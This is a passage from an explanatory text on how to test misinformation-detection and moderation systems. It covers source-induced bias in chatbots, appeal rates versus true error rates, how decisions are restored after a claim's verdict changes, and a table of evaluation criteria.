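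The choice of sources can also bias a system. In a study by He and colleagues, one chatbot was limited to left-leaning news sites and another to right-leaning ones, and both were told to consult fact-checkers where possible. The chatbot with left-leaning sources recognised 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the one with right-leaning sources recognised 80% to 86%. When given the choice, people mostly picked the chatbot that matched their politics, so those who preferred the one with right-leaning sources would have seen more true headlines wrongly doubted.

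Appeals can reveal mistakes, but mistakes can be common even when appeals are rare. If 5% of the 4,950 wrongly flagged users appeal and all of them win, the platform reverses about 248 decisions, or 4% of its 5,850 flags, even though 85% of the flags are wrong. A tester needs to check a random sample of flags that nobody appealed, and record how long a successful appeal takes and how many of the post's views are still to come when it succeeds.

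Sometimes the verdict on a whole claim changes, not just the decision on one post. Lu and Setiawan recall that in April 2020 Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and that it allowed them again on 27 May 2021, when the idea had begun to attract serious attention. To correct its earlier decisions after such a change, a system must have stored which posts it flagged, when and on what evidence. Testers can check this by reversing one old verdict and measuring how many of the affected posts the system finds and how quickly it restores them. The system fails the test if it restores only the post whose author complained.

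### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | Reason | Measure | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | Variants of one claim keep circulating | Score on claims that first appeared after a cut-off date, using evidence from that time | Dividing posts at random |
| Edited wording | People shorten, reword and update stories | Average score, and the score on each claim's most damaging edit | Testing only the wording that a fact-checker saw |
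| Languages and dialects | Stories cross into communities with less training data | A separate score and margin of error for each | Reporting one average |
| Grouping of variants | One decision applies to every post in a group | Pair precision and recall, and the number of denials grouped with rumours | Grouping by topic instead of by claim |
| Workload | Misleading posts are rare and analysts are few | Precision among the items that analysts have time to review | Using a test set that is half misleading |
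| Confidence and abstention | Early evidence is incomplete | Gap between confidence and results; accuracy at each share of claims answered | Calibrating on a different mix of posts |
| Timeliness | Most views come early | Share of eventual views still to come | Leaving out the analyst's own working time |
| Harm | Many false claims have little effect | Share of the most serious cases near the top of the list | Ranking by falsity or views alone |
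| Help to analysts | People may rely on wrong outputs | Accuracy and recorded time for analysts, the system and both; accuracy where the system is wrong | Asking users whether they felt faster |
| Wrongly flagged speech | Corrections and jokes resemble the rumour | Rate of false alarms for each kind of post | Reporting one overall rate |
| Political even-handedness | Misleading posts are not spread evenly | Both error rates for each political group | Comparing the number of flags |
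| Appeals | Systems make mistakes and verdicts change | Errors in a random sample of flags; time until a post is restored | Treating few appeals as few errors |
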